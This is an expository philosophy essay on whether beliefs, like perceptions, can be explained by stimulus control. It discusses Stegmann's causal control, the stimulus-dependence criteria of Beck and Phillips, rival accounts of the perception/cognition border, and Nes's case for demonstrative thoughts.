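# Whether beliefs, like perceptions, can be explained by stimulus control

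## What stimulus control is and what it is meant to explain

Suppose someone sees that a clock reads three and, in bed that night, believes that tomorrow's meeting is at three. Both mental states concern a time of day, and both can be mistaken, because the clock may have stopped or the meeting may have moved. But they depend on the world in different ways. The perception lasts only while light from the clock face reaches the person's eyes, and it changes when the hands move. The belief persists in a dark room, where nothing to do with the meeting reaches the senses.

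Many philosophers explain perception by the dependence that the clock illustrates. They think a perception is a state that is supposed to follow whatever is striking the senses at the time. They disagree about whether the same explanation extends to beliefs and other thoughts. Some hold that the world also controls belief, but more slowly and over a longer time. Others hold that thought differs from perception because it is free from such control. If the first group is right, a single theory might explain how any mental state comes to be about the world, but if the second is right, thought needs its own theory.

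### Perceptions, beliefs and what they are about

*Perception* covers seeing, hearing, touching and the other uses of the senses. *Cognition* covers thinking, reasoning, solving problems and planning. *The perception/cognition distinction* (Nes, Sundberg and Watzl, 2021) starts from clear cases like these rather than a definition, because finding a good account of the border is the aim of the debate. Picturing your kitchen from memory is harder to classify, because it feels much like seeing the kitchen but doesn't require the kitchen to be in view. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) uses the label "perception-first" for approaches that ask how perception differs from everything that comes after it. These approaches place memory and mental imagery outside perception, along with belief.

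A *belief* is a state of taking something to be so. Philosophers call beliefs, perceptions, desires and fears *intentional states*, meaning that they are about something, not that they are deliberate. The *content* of such a state is what it represents as being so. The belief that the meeting is at three and the fear that it is at three have the same content but involve different attitudes towards it. Perceptions and mental images can also be right or wrong. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* include an accurate visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red and an inaccurate image of George Washington with dreadlocks.

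The *distal object* is the thing in the world, here the clock. The *proximal stimulus* is the energy that reaches a sense organ, here the pattern of light the clock casts on the retina. Either can vary without the other. A good photograph of a clock face, held at the right distance, puts much the same light on the retina as the clock would, and the same clock sends different light to the eye at noon and at dusk.

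Stimulus control is control by the proximal stimulus, which in vision is the pattern of light on the retina. But when a person sees that a clock reads three, her perception is about the clock, not her retina. So the question of which states stimuli control is separate from whether that control explains what the states are about.

### Causal control, from music boxes to the mind

The notion of control used here comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Causal control and genetic causation*, Stegmann (2014) asks what biologists could mean by saying that DNA "controls" the making of other molecules, when many other things also help cause it. He adopts the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if there are background circumstances in which an intervention that changed only X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Because so many things count as causes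 by that standard, Stegmann looks at how a whole series of effects comes about.

A series of three events, F, G and H, may form a chain in which F causes G and G causes H. For example, pressing the button of an electric bell closes a circuit, which lets a current flow. Stegmann calls this internal ordering. Alternatively, each event may have its own cause outside the series, so that P causes F, Q causes G and R causes H, while F, G and H have no influence on one another. This is external ordering. Barometer readings on three consecutive days are externally ordered, because each reading depends on that day's air pressure and not on the previous day's reading.

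A music box works like the barometer. Pegs on a turning cylinder strike the teeth of a comb, and each tone depends on the peg striking at that moment, regardless of which tone came before. Removing one peg removes one tone from the tune and leaves the others unchanged. When a cell copies a strand of DNA, each base in the old strand likewise determines which base goes into the matching place in the new one, with thymine opposite adenine and cytosine opposite guanine.

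To make a protein, the cell first transcribes DNA into messenger RNA, whose codons (groups of three bases) then determine the order of the amino acids. Stegmann avoids shortening this to "amino acids follow DNA bases" because in eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA along the way, which leaves the DNA template with little influence on the finished sequence.

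His account also shows why control is more than causation. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that joins the new bases together, is a cause of every step in the copying, since no base is added without it. But it does not affect *which* base is added, so it does not order the series.

Stegmann distinguishes external from internal *ordering*. He treats them as ends of a spectrum, with mixed cases in between, and uses the word "control" only for the external end. A series whose members simply cause one another is internally ordered, but in his terms nothing controls it. Philosophers who say that a thinker controls her thoughts from within mean something different, *organismic control*, which is the subject's ability to call up or use a representation without a stimulus that prompts it.

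Applied to the mind, the definition is that a series of states ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ is *stimulus-controlled* when there is a series of proximal stimuli ⟨S1, S2, S3, …⟩ such that S1 causes P1, S2 causes P2, and so on.

Suppose a driver watches a traffic light go from red to green to amber and back to red. The stimuli S1 to S4 are the red, green, amber and red light on her retina, in that order. The perceptions P1 to P4 are her seeing the lamp as red, green, amber and red. We can test for control by changing one stimulus and leaving the rest alone. If an engineer holds the signal at green through the third step, P3 becomes her seeing the lamp as green, but P4 is still her seeing it as red.

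Suppose she has a passenger who knows the sequence, shuts his eyes after the first red and pictures the remaining colours in time with the signal. His states match hers one for one. But the engineer's intervention doesn't affect them, so he pictures amber while the lamp shows green. If he loses his place at the second step and pictures amber too early, he also gets the third and fourth steps wrong, because each picture prompts the next. States can therefore match stimuli without being controlled by them, and establishing control requires knowing what would happen to the states if a stimulus changed.

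Even the driver's series may not be at the very end of Stegmann's spectrum. Someone who has stared at a red lamp sees a pale wall as faintly greenish for a while afterwards, so the earlier state of her visual system affects the later one. This is a reason to treat control as a matter of degree, but hardly a reason to deny that light controls what she sees.

### Functions and malfunctions

Control concerns what causes what, whereas a function is what something is supposed to do. The heart's function is to pump blood. A stopped heart still has that function, which is why it has failed and a stone, which doesn't pump blood either, has not. Something can malfunction only if it has a function. Functions can come from natural selection, from learning or, as with clocks, from a designer.

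A state has the *function of being stimulus-controlled* when stimuli are supposed to control it, so that it counts as a malfunction if they don't. Arguably, this function belongs primarily to the mechanism that produces the state, and the state inherits it from that mechanism.

Philosophers appeal to functions here to account for hallucination. A driver who hallucinates a red lamp has no red light on her retina, so no stimulus controls her state, yet we are strongly inclined to class her state with seeing rather than believing. Nes and colleagues set out the natural reply, which is that the hallucination comes from a mechanism that has the function of responding to stimuli but has malfunctioned. Clarke and Beck compare this to a basketball shot, which is still a shot when it misses the hoop. The passenger with his eyes shut doesn't respond to the signal either, but nothing in him has malfunctioned.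 The reply assumes that we can tell mechanisms apart by their functions, and Nes and colleagues leave open whether we can. Jacob Beck and Ben Phillips, the two philosophers who have done the most with the appeal to functions, both define perception by a function of responding to stimuli.

Stimuli can also control thoughts that don't have the function of following them. Suppose every church bell reminds a man of his grandmother. Because each peal causes a thought of her, his thoughts form a stimulus-controlled series on the bare definition. But if the bell rings one Sunday and he thinks of lunch instead, nothing has malfunctioned. Showing that stimuli in fact cause some thoughts therefore does not show that the thoughts are supposed to follow them.

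### Momentary and historical control

Clarke and Beck distinguish seeing from believing by what sustains each state. Light on the retina sustains seeing. If you close your eyes, you no longer see Times Square, though you can still believe, remember or imagine that it is in front of you. Stimuli can still help explain a belief without sustaining it. The person in bed believes that the meeting is at three because she read that in a message at noon, some ten hours ago. If she had read that it was at four, she would now believe that instead.

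*Momentary control* is control of a state by stimuli that are present now or were a moment ago. *Historical control* is control by earlier stimuli, through learning and revision. *Extrinsic control* is any control of a state by something outside the subject, whether momentary or historical.

The words "a moment ago" allow for the time nerve signals take. Nes and colleagues observe that, strictly, even perception connects a person with something slightly in the past. How long a moment may last is open to dispute. Clarke and Beck report an objection from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who points to one visual memory that keeps a good deal of detail for up to half a second and another that holds the scene steady across eye movements of 30 to 50 milliseconds. If perception requires present stimulation, both memories count as cognition, which Burge finds unacceptable. A longer window would make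 them count as perception, but its defenders would then have to justify choosing that length over another. This is only a slight difficulty for belief, because no plausible window is long enough to run from noon to bedtime.

Most actual states involve more than one kind of control. The light now on her retina determines whether she sees the clock as reading three or four, so her seeing is under momentary control. But she can read a clock only because somebody once taught her, so her seeing is also under the control of past stimuli.

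Remembering also divides into the content of a memory and the occasion of recalling it. If she recalls at bedtime how the clock looked that afternoon, the content is under historical control, because the light then determined what she recalls. A chime from the hall may prompt the recall, or she may recall the clock without a prompt, in which case the occasion is under organismic control.

Believing fits Stegmann's model less closely than perceiving does. If a reader gets a message that says "the meeting is at three", she forms one belief, and a later message that says "the meeting is at four" replaces it with another. These beliefs follow the messages much as tones follow pegs. But suppose the later message says "an hour later than planned". Her new belief then depends on both the message and her old belief, since if she had thought the meeting was at two, she would now think it was at three.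 This moves the series of beliefs some way towards internal ordering, and inference moves it further. If she believes that the meeting is at four and that the journey takes half an hour, she can conclude that she must leave by half past three. No stimulus matches that conclusion as a peg matches a tone, although stimuli contributed to both premises. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether those stimuli thereby control the conclusion.

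Neither perceptions nor beliefs can be changed at will, which makes it tempting to treat belief as a slow kind of perception. Clarke and Beck note that a person attending to a red traffic light will almost certainly see red, however much she would like to see green. Similarly, a person offered $100 to believe that she is standing on her desk will struggle to earn the money unless she first climbs onto it. Wanting to believe something is therefore not enough to produce the belief, but this does not show that the world produces it, because the person's other beliefs might do so instead.

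### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that stimulus control explains beliefs as well as perceptions has weaker and stronger versions, and an argument for a weaker version may not support a stronger one.

The weakest version of the claim is that *some thoughts function to be stimulus-controlled*. The most likely candidates are *demonstrative thoughts*, in which a person picks out something she perceives as "that", as when she thinks "that noise is crackling". If no noise reaches her ears, "that" refers to nothing. According to Nes and colleagues, even Beck grants that such thoughts depend on stimuli. This version does not apply to the belief about tomorrow's meeting, which is not a demonstrative thought.

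A stronger version holds that *all beliefs are under extrinsic control*. A single belief that nothing outside the subject controls would refute it, and the obvious place to look for one is among conclusions reached by long reasoning. The claim also risks being true but trivial. Nobody doubts that a person must have had some contact with the world to have beliefs about meetings. In that sense, past stimuli are like polymerase in DNA copying, which keeps the process going without determining the result. To say something worth disputing, a defender must claim that *which* beliefs a person has depends on *which* stimuli she has encountered.

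The strongest version holds that this control explains what beliefs are about. It resembles the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls causal-informational, which base a representation's content on the information it carries about what causes it, or would cause it. The standard objection is that carrying information is much more common than representing. Smoke, tree trunks and thermostats carry information about their causes without representing them in the way a belief represents something, and the tones of a music box follow its pegs without being about them. Stegmann reads "DNA carries information" as a claim about external ordering, and he is clear that this reading attributes no meaning or content to the molecule.

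Defenders of the strongest version therefore have to add something to stimulus control, and many add functions. Suppose that a zebra in the mist causes someone to think "horse". If the thought were about whatever causes it, it would be about horses-or-misty-zebras, and it could not be mistaken. Teleological theories explain content by function. On such a theory, the mechanism behind the thought has the function of indicating horses, so the thought is about a horse, it is false, and the mechanism has malfunctioned. Fred Dretske's version separates seeing from believing. An experience of a property comes from a system that evolved to indicate that property, while a thought gets its function through learning. Jerry Fodor argued instead that zebras cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, and that horses would still cause them if zebras did not, so the thoughts are about horses. Other philosophers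 hold that a thought's content depends at least partly on its relations to the person's other thoughts. On their view, someone could know every stimulus behind a belief and still not know what the belief is about.

The belief about tomorrow's meeting is a harder case for the strongest version than the zebra. When the subject sees the clock, her seeing is about the clock and is also caused by it, through the light it sends. Her belief was caused by a message, but it is about a meeting that has not happened yet and so has caused nothing. Someone who thinks that control explains content has to explain how the stimuli that did reach her gave her a belief about something that has sent her none. The explanation would presumably appeal to the earlier meetings, clocks and mornings from which she learned what it is for a meeting to be at three.

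## The view that only perception is controlled by stimuli

Some philosophers distinguish perceptions from other mental states by whether present stimuli are supposed to control them. On their view, seeing the clock meets this condition, but believing that the meeting is at three does not, and neither do memories or mental images.

The idea dates back at least to 1689, when John Locke wrote that simple ideas enter the mind by the senses and are the effects of powers in things. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) calls it a common view that perception depends on stimuli more than thought does, and lists Jesse Prinz and Elisabeth Camp among the philosophers who have expressed it. Jacob Beck and Ben Phillips turned this view into exact criteria.

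### Beck's two formulas

Beck calls a state *stimulus-dependent* when present proximal stimulation causally sustains it. In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck argues that perception is stimulus-dependent, while cognition need not be. Beck's reason is that perceiving means using the senses, whose function is to extract information from proximal stimuli.

His first formula from 2018 to use functions is called S-D FUNCTION. It classifies a type of mental state as perceptual if, necessarily, every occurrence of that type has the function of being stimulus-dependent. All other types are classified as cognitive, including daydreams and mental images as well as beliefs.

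Beck's example of a helmet that sustains its wearer's belief about the population of Omaha shows why the formula has to be so demanding. While she wears it, her belief depends on present stimulation, just as her perception of the room does, but she is not perceiving how many people live in Omaha. S-D FUNCTION correctly implies that the belief is not a perception, for two reasons. First, beliefs about Omaha are not supposed to depend on present stimulation, so if the helmet broke and the belief survived, nothing in her would have malfunctioned. Second, even if an engineer built the helmet so that her belief would depend on its signals, which might give her belief that function, other people hold the same belief without a helmet, so some occurrences of the belief would still lack the function.

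Beck uses the idea of a malfunctioning mechanism to count two kinds of hallucination as perceptual. In what he calls an exogenous hallucination, stimuli reach the senses but do not control the resulting experience. In an endogenous hallucination, the experience occurs without any stimulus. Either kind is perceptual if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce stimulus-dependent states.

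Some hallucinations may come from a different mechanism. If a person's imagination runs out of control and she mistakes the result for a real scene, Beck would class her state as cognitive. He uses evidence from the brain to distinguish such states from perceptual hallucinations. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost their sight through eye disease have vivid and complex hallucinations, often with no other mental health problem. A 1998 brain-imaging study linked these hallucinations to activity in areas of the visual cortex that are closely involved in seeing, and Beck concludes that they are perceptual. In some later models of the syndrome, however, the brain's expectations about what is there outweigh the little information still coming from the eyes. If these models are right, the mechanisms of seeing and imagining may be too entangled for a brain scan to show which one produced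 the hallucination. Beck could still be right that there are two kinds of hallucination, but it would be hard to know which kind a patient has.

Beck then made his formula stricter to exclude demonstrative thoughts, in which a stimulus determines what "that" refers to. Under the new formula, S-D FULL, a type of state is perceptual only if every *element* of it has the function of being stimulus-dependent. An element is any part of the state that represents something, such as an object or a property. Block gives the example of someone who sees a bird's spots as it flies by, and who can also judge that the bird has spots when it is only a dot on the horizon. When the bird is that far away, light from it determines which bird she is thinking of, but her thinking of it as spotted does not depend on light from the spots. Her judgment is still working as judgments should, so the element that represents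 the spots does not have the function of being stimulus-dependent, and the judgment is cognitive.

### Phillips's criterion and the problem of delay

Phillips's 2019 criterion classifies processes, whereas Beck's formulas classify states. According to Phillips, a process is perceptual if and only if it has the function of producing representations of things in the environment by being under the control of the proximal stimuli that those things produce. The difference between states and processes matters little in practice, because Beck also thinks that a state gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. Phillips's use of Stegmann's notion of control matters more. On this notion, a series of perceptions follows a series of stimuli as the tones of a music box follow its pegs.

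The word "sustains" suggests that the stimulus and the state exist at the same time, as when a bracket sustains a shelf. But nerve signals from a toe can take a tenth of a second or more to reach the brain, which then needs some further milliseconds to produce a perception. If someone taps your toe three times very quickly, each tap may be over before you feel it, so it can't support the feeling as a bracket supports a shelf. Control avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the first tap cause the first feeling, the second tap the second feeling, and so on, and a constant delay doesn't change which tap causes which feeling. Beck could reply that one thing can also sustain another after a delay, as logs put on a fire some time ago sustain it now. This reply seems fair, but it brings his notion closer to Phillips's.

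Phillips's criterion also refers to the distal object. When someone sees a clock, her perception represents the clock, and the clock produces the light that controls her perception. When a church bell reminds a man of his grandmother, the bell produces the sound but his thought represents her, so the thought fails Phillips's test whatever its function. The criterion presupposes that a perception represents the clock and specifies which stimuli should control it, so it is not a theory of content. Beck's formulas likewise specify which states are perceptual but don't explain why those states represent what they do.

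Phillips adds a narrower criterion for the individual senses. A process meets it only if it has the function of being controlled by stimuli specific to one sense, such as light for vision, or by a specific mix of such stimuli. If a brain process kept a rough count of events and had the function of responding to any stimulus, whether flashes, clicks or taps, it would presumably meet the broad criterion but not the narrow one.

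Phillips has two criteria because he is a pluralist about the border between perception and cognition. Clarke and Beck distinguish purists, who think one account of the border takes priority over the others, from pluralists, who think there are several independent and equally legitimate borders. Beck's 2018 account is purist. Phillips thinks different questions about the mind may call for different borders, but that all of them involve dependence on stimuli. A counterexample to one of his criteria would therefore be less damaging than a counterexample to S-D FULL.

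### Rival accounts of the border

Philosophers have also tried to draw the border by the format of mental representations, by what it is like to be in a mental state, and by the architecture of the mind. Each approach has trouble with a case that is easy to classify by stimulus control.

Ned Block holds that perception and cognition differ in the kind of representation they use. Perception, in his view, is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, whereas cognition has none of these features by its nature. A representation is *iconic*, roughly, when differences of degree in it mirror differences of degree in what it represents. Beck's review of Block's book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature. A *propositional* representation is made up of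 concepts and has the logical structure that reasoning needs. Block argues that perception lacks this structure because it contains no "not" and no "or". You can believe that a handkerchief is not red, or that it is either red or blue, but you cannot see it that way.

Mental imagery is the test case for this account. When you picture a sofa to work out whether it will fit through a doorway, your image appears to have the same format as a perception of the sofa. Block accepts this, and also that you are thinking rather than perceiving. He says the image is inside a "cognitive envelope". Beck asks what the envelope is. If it is working memory, the temporary store for information in use, then something other than format makes the image cognitive. If it is a surrounding propositional thought, then imagery should never occur in cognition without one. Beck doubts this, because people seem able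 to rotate Tetris pieces in their heads without thinking any proposition about them.

Since adults always have propositional thought available, Beck takes his clearest example from a hummingbird. The long-tailed hummingbird often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower will still be empty, and if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. To time its visit, the bird has to multiply the rate at which the flower refills by the time since it was last emptied. Experiments with artificial flowers have shown that hummingbirds do optimize their visits this way. Beck argues that they can do so using only *analog magnitude representations*, which represent quantities such as rate and duration approximately and which Block agrees are iconic. The bird's estimate of the nectar isn't a perception, because the nectar is too far away to perceive,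 and it isn't a propositional thought either. If stimulus control is what distinguishes perception from cognition, the bird's estimate and the image of the sofa are both cognitive, because neither is supposed to be controlled by present light.

Block can reply that perception is iconic by nature, while thinking only sometimes uses iconic representations. He also lists differences between perceptions and the images that people use in thinking. For example, the images may be less fine-grained. But even if we know that a representation is iconic, we still can't tell which side of the border it is on. Block himself says that people don't normally count imagery as perception because it "does not function to be stimulus-dependent", which is Beck's criterion. Beck suggests that Block has really found a different border, between propositional thought and everything simpler, including perception.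 If so, the two accounts are compatible. In his review, Beck also doubts Block's claim that perception is iconic throughout, since people seem to perceive things that do not come in degrees, such as the speech sounds /da/ and /ga/.

The **phenomenal character** of a state is what it is like to be in it. Seeing seven apples is very different from thinking of seven apples, and David Hume used a difference in liveliness to separate impressions from ideas. But some perceptions are faint. In a 1910 experiment, Cheves Perky asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, while they stared at a white screen. Without telling them, she projected a faint picture of the object onto the screen. They described images that clearly reflected details of the picture, such as its orientation, but thought they were only imagining.

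Unconscious perception is a harder case for the phenomenal account. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they respond accurately to things placed there. Many scientists and philosophers conclude that these people perceive without consciousness. If they are right, these perceptual states have no phenomenal character, so phenomenal character cannot be what makes them perceptual. Stimulus control can still explain why they are perceptual, because light controls the response. Some philosophers deny that perception is ever unconscious and suggest that these patients have very faint experiences. That would answer the objection, but the phenomenal account would still need a way to tell faint perceptions from vivid imaginings.

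The architecture of the mind concerns which mental systems can use which information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. This suggests that vision works without access to what the person believes. Disputed evidence suggests that beliefs sometimes alter how things look, for instance by making a grey banana look slightly yellow. Green (2023) still favours an architectural account. Clarke and Beck describe E. J. Green's proposal, the dimension restriction hypothesis, which allows for such effects. A dimension is a respect in which things can vary, such as hue or orientation. According to Green, cognition can change the value that perception assigns on a dimension, but it cannot give perception a new dimension. For example, you can learn to distinguish Manzano bananas from Cavendish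 ones without your visual system acquiring a Manzano dimension.

Knowledge of grammar seems to have the same restriction. English speakers can tell that in "Ann said that the pilot had praised her", the word "her" cannot refer to the pilot. The processes behind this judgment use a fixed set of grammatical categories. People know a great deal about colours and ordinal numbers, but no known language makes a sentence's grammaticality depend on the colour of what it describes or on whether a certain word comes fifth. If a restriction to fixed dimensions were enough to make a process perceptual, using grammar would be perceiving. But people use grammar to speak as well as to listen, and they can judge a sentence they have only imagined. Since no stimulus has to be present, a criterion that requires stimulus control excludes grammar.

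Green's hypothesis would fail to explain why grammar isn't perception even if, as a defender might say, grammar isn't cognition either but belongs to some third system. Clarke and Beck note that some defenders of architectural accounts, including Green, are open to adding a further condition. If that condition is dependence on stimuli, an architectural account could supplement Beck's criterion but no longer replace it.

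### Hidden parts and familiar faces

Clarke and Beck discuss two objections to stimulus-dependence from the philosopher Sergio Cermeño-Aínsa. His first example is *amodal completion*, which is seeing a partly hidden object as whole. If your mother is standing half behind a wall, you see her as continuing behind it. But no light from her hidden half reaches your eyes, so it may seem that no stimulus controls that part of your perception. You also need to know what she looks like to fill in the hidden half correctly, which suggests that the completion is partly cognitive.

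Clarke and Beck reply that light from the visible half is necessary to sustain the completion, so you could not complete her left side if you didn't see her right side. They add that beliefs can influence a perception without turning it into cognition. The test for control partly supports them. If a stranger stood behind the wall in her place, different light would reach your eyes and you would complete a different figure, even with the same background knowledge. The light therefore determines which completion you get, although your knowledge makes the completion possible.

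This reply suits Beck's formulas better than Phillips's criterion, which requires control by stimuli that the represented thing produces. The hidden half of your mother produces none. Phillips would presumably have to say that you represent your mother as a whole, and that she does produce the light. That sounds right for people and cats, but it may be less obvious for simple shapes. For example, when a grey stripe crosses a white area, you see a single white surface continuing behind it. Your visual system could have taken the two white areas for separate surfaces, so the light alone does not establish that it came from one thing.

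The objection matters because most objects that a person sees in a day are partly hidden, and most are of familiar kinds. If every completion that drew on knowledge counted as cognitive, perception in Beck's sense would hardly occur outside a laboratory.

The second example is *visual categorization*, such as recognizing a woman in the distance as your mother. This seems to be part of seeing her, but it also seems to use the concept of your mother, and you can go on thinking that the woman is your mother after you close your eyes. On S-D FULL, the recognition is therefore not perceptual, because one element of the state lacks the required function. Clarke and Beck suggest treating recognition as a hybrid, neither purely perceptual nor purely cognitive. Similarly, Abid's *Recognition and the perception–cognition divide* calls the recognition of particular people, objects and places an "interface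 capacity" that straddles the border between perception and cognition.

Other philosophers think that at least some categorization happens inside the visual system. In experiments by Mary Potter and colleagues in 2014, people could reliably categorize pictures that appeared for only 13 milliseconds. Eric Mandelbaum argues that this leaves no time for cognition to help, so vision itself must be applying concepts. Clarke and Beck answer that the brain can keep working on a picture for much longer than the 13 milliseconds it is on the screen. Response times were around 120 milliseconds in some of the studies Mandelbaum cites. In that time, vision could pass a representation of shapes to cognition, where it could trigger a concept. They also point out that people who had spotted a picture of the right category could usually say which of two such pictures they had seen. So the participants had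 evidently kept a good deal of visual detail, which cognition could have used to categorize the picture. The speed of categorization is compatible with both views.

### Block's objections and Beck's replies

Block rejects stimulus-dependence as a way to draw the border between perception and cognition. His main objection concerns the judgments closest to perception, such as judging that a ball is red and round as you look at it. Block calls such a judgment *minimal* if it only puts into concepts what you perceive, *immediate* if it involves no inference, and *direct* if it rests on a simultaneous perception with nothing in between. A judgment that meets all these conditions seems to depend on the stimulus as much as the perception does. If so, stimulus-dependence cannot be what distinguishes them.

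Beck replies that the judgment needs the stimulus to begin but not to continue. You can look at Times Square, judge that it is crowded, shut your eyes and keep the same judgment. Whether this answers Block depends on what counts as the same judgment. On Block's definition, a direct judgment rests on a current perception, so whatever remains when you close your eyes is no longer direct. Block could say that a memory or a lasting belief has replaced the judgment, while Beck could say that you are in the same state throughout and only its relation to the scene has changed. Beck's view has some advantage, because nothing in your thinking has to change when your eyes close. But to turn this into an argument, he needs a principled way to say when one mental state ends and another begins.

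The reply is also less useful to Phillips, because control in his sense concerns only what causes each state, not what happens to it afterwards. He can allow for nerve delays because he drops the requirement that the stimulus maintain the state, but Beck uses that requirement against Block. If you judge "red", then "green", then "red" again as a lamp changes, light causes each judgment, so it controls the series in Phillips's sense. Phillips therefore has to argue that judgments, unlike perceptions, do not have the *function* of being controlled by the stimuli.

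Block considers a second objection from Jake Quilty-Dunn. A concept such as SWAN can occur in thought when no swan is present, so it does not have the function of being stimulus-dependent. S-D FULL therefore implies that no perception can contain that concept. Quilty-Dunn objects that this rules out conceptual perception by definition, although only experiments can settle whether it exists. He points to an experiment in which Robert Gordon and David Irwin showed people two objects on a screen, one labelled "apple" and the other "bread". The labels disappeared, the objects moved, and a picture appeared on one of them. People had to say whether the picture matched either label, and they answered faster when an apple appeared on the object that had carried the word "apple" than when it appeared on the other object. The mind's record of the object thus seemed to include the abstract kind *apple*,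 and Quilty-Dunn holds that this record belongs to perception. Block thinks that such records are iconic in perception and acquire concepts only in working memory.

Beck replies that the evidence in 2018 seemed to him to show that perception is nonconceptual, so he deliberately wrote a criterion that implies this. He also finds it odd that Block raises this objection, since Block himself thinks that perception is nonconceptual by its nature. This is a fair reply to Block but a weaker one to Quilty-Dunn, who reads the evidence differently and wants a definition of perception that both sides can use while they argue about whether perception is conceptual.

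Block also calls the criterion "pre-scientific", because it doesn't identify a hidden nature that perceptions share. Beck accepts that the distinction is shallow but denies that this makes it unscientific. The distinction between carnivores and herbivores is shallow too, since it rests on what they eat, and carnivores need not share a digestive enzyme or any other hidden feature. Yet a palaeontologist who learns that a new species of dinosaur was a carnivore can draw many conclusions about it. Beck thinks the distinction between perception and cognition is useful in the same way.

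### One capacity used in two ways

Beck has since changed his account, partly in response to the dispute about concepts. The new version comes from his work with Casey O'Callaghan. In *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*, O'Callaghan proposes that perception and cognition are families of psychological capacities that differ in how people exercise them. A capacity is perceptual if a person can exercise it in a stimulus-dependent way, and cognitive if she can exercise it in a stimulus-independent way. The approach is "adverbialist" because it concerns how someone uses a capacity, just as an adverb describes how someone does something.

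Some capacities meet both conditions. Beck's example is the capacity behind visual imagery, which you use perceptually when you watch a couch go through a doorway and cognitively when you picture it going through. A concept such as SWAN could also occur in perception on one occasion and in thought on another, so the new account no longer has the consequence that Quilty-Dunn objected to.

The sense of approximate number is a more surprising example. People can see roughly how many jellybeans are on a counter, and they seem to use the same capacity for rough arithmetic. In a 1999 brain-imaging study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that asking people whether 4 + 5 was closer to 8 or to 3 was associated with activity in the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain. Asking whether 4 + 5 was 9 or 7 was associated with activity in other areas, including part of the frontal cortex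 involved in language. Patients with parietal damage have trouble with approximate but not exact arithmetic, and patients with damage to the frontal language areas show the reverse. Beck concludes that approximate arithmetic uses the representations with which people see how many jellybeans there are, and not simply the precise number concepts of ordinary thought.

Beck and O'Callaghan describe the result as a "principled but soft border". It is principled because the two ways of exercising a capacity are still clearly different, and soft because one capacity can belong to both sides. Whether the sense of number is perceptual or cognitive therefore depends on how it is being used. S-D FUNCTION and S-D FULL both assigned each type of state to one side, and the new account gives that up.

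This makes hallucinations harder to account for. According to Clarke and Beck, a hallucination can count as perceptual because it results from unsuccessfully exercising a perceptual capacity. But if seeing and picturing use the same capacity, then deliberately picturing a red lamp also exercises a perceptual capacity, even though picturing is supposed to be cognitive. Neither the person who hallucinates a red lamp nor the person who pictures one has any red light on the retina. To distinguish the two cases, Beck and O'Callaghan seem to need to say that the capacity was supposed to be following a stimulus on that occasion in the person hallucinating, but not in the person picturing. A function of being stimulus-controlled would then belong to particular uses of a capacity.

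The overlap also bears on what gives a state its content. When someone looks at the jellybeans, light from them controls her estimate of how many there are. When she adds two numbers roughly in her head, she uses the same capacity, although no jellybeans are in view. If the capacity represents number both times, momentary control cannot explain why the second estimate is about a number. Someone who wants to explain its content by stimuli would have to appeal to historical control, perhaps by the groups of things she has seen.

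## Thoughts whose job is to follow a present stimulus

Beck and Phillips use the function of being stimulus-controlled to separate perception from thought. Their approach works only if every perception has that function and no thought does. Nes (2023), in *Perception needs modular stimulus-control*, agrees that a process without the function, such as the use of grammar, cannot be perceptual. But he argues that some thought has it too, and describes three kinds of thinking whose function is to follow present stimuli. If he is right about even one of them, some thoughts have the function of being stimulus-controlled, which is the weakest version of the thesis.

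### Thinking "that noise is crackling"

Suppose a woman on the telephone hears interference on the line and thinks "that noise is crackling". She picks out the noise by hearing it rather than by a description such as "the loudest noise in the room", so her thought needs the sound in order to refer to anything. Nes infers that the processes behind such thoughts arguably have the function of keeping them under the control of stimuli. Nobody designed this function, so it presumably comes from nature, as the function of hearing does. Yet the woman's judgment about the noise seems to be a case of thinking.

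We can't automatically infer what a thought is supposed to do from what it needs. A fire needs oxygen, but getting oxygen isn't its function. A thought that purports to pick out a noise has failed if it picks out nothing, whereas a fire that goes out hasn't failed at anything.

Beck designed S-D FULL to avoid classing demonstrative thoughts as perceptions. It requires every element of a perception to have the function of being stimulus-dependent. He argues that a demonstrative thought always contains an element that lacks this function, because "that" needs a descriptive concept to fix what it refers to. If someone says "that is that" with no such concept in mind, nothing seems to settle whether she means the noise, its pitch or the telephone. The concept NOISE would settle it. But descriptive concepts can perform their function without a matching stimulus, as SPOTTED does in the judgment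 about the distant bird.

Nes replies that attention could settle what "that" refers to. A driver can attend to one lamp among several and to its colour. If she then thinks "that is thus", her thought may have the definite content that the lamp is red, although she has used no descriptive concept. Beck's idea that demonstratives need guidance comes from Tyler Burge. But Nes reads Burge as requiring only that *perception* represent the object as having some property, such as a shape, not that the thought contain a concept of that property. If purely demonstrative thoughts are possible, all their elements have the function of following stimuli, and S-D FULL wrongly counts them as perceptions.

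A defender of Beck might doubt that attention is precise enough, since attending to the lamp's colour may not settle whether "thus" means red in general or this exact shade. But Nes needs only some purely demonstrative thoughts, and a thought about the exact shade would do. The defender might also point out that most demonstrative thoughts contain descriptive concepts as well. This doesn't help, because S-D FULL applies to types of state, and if "demonstrative thought" is a type, "purely demonstrative thought" seems to be one too.

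Nes also argues that Beck's reply fails even if every demonstrative thought needs a descriptive concept. In the example of the distant bird, SPOTTED does not pick out the bird. A concept that did, perhaps BIRD, would have to respond to the light now arriving, or it could not distinguish one thing in view from another. When descriptive concepts only help "that" to refer, as in "that bird is thus", every element of the thought again seems to have the function of following stimuli.

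S-D FULL may also exclude some perceptions. When you see a single light straight ahead in the dark, you also have a sense that there is space to its right, although you see nothing there. Perception arguably also contains counterparts of "here" and "now". Nes doubts that these elements have the function of being stimulus-controlled. If they don't, seeing the light is not a perception by Beck's formula.

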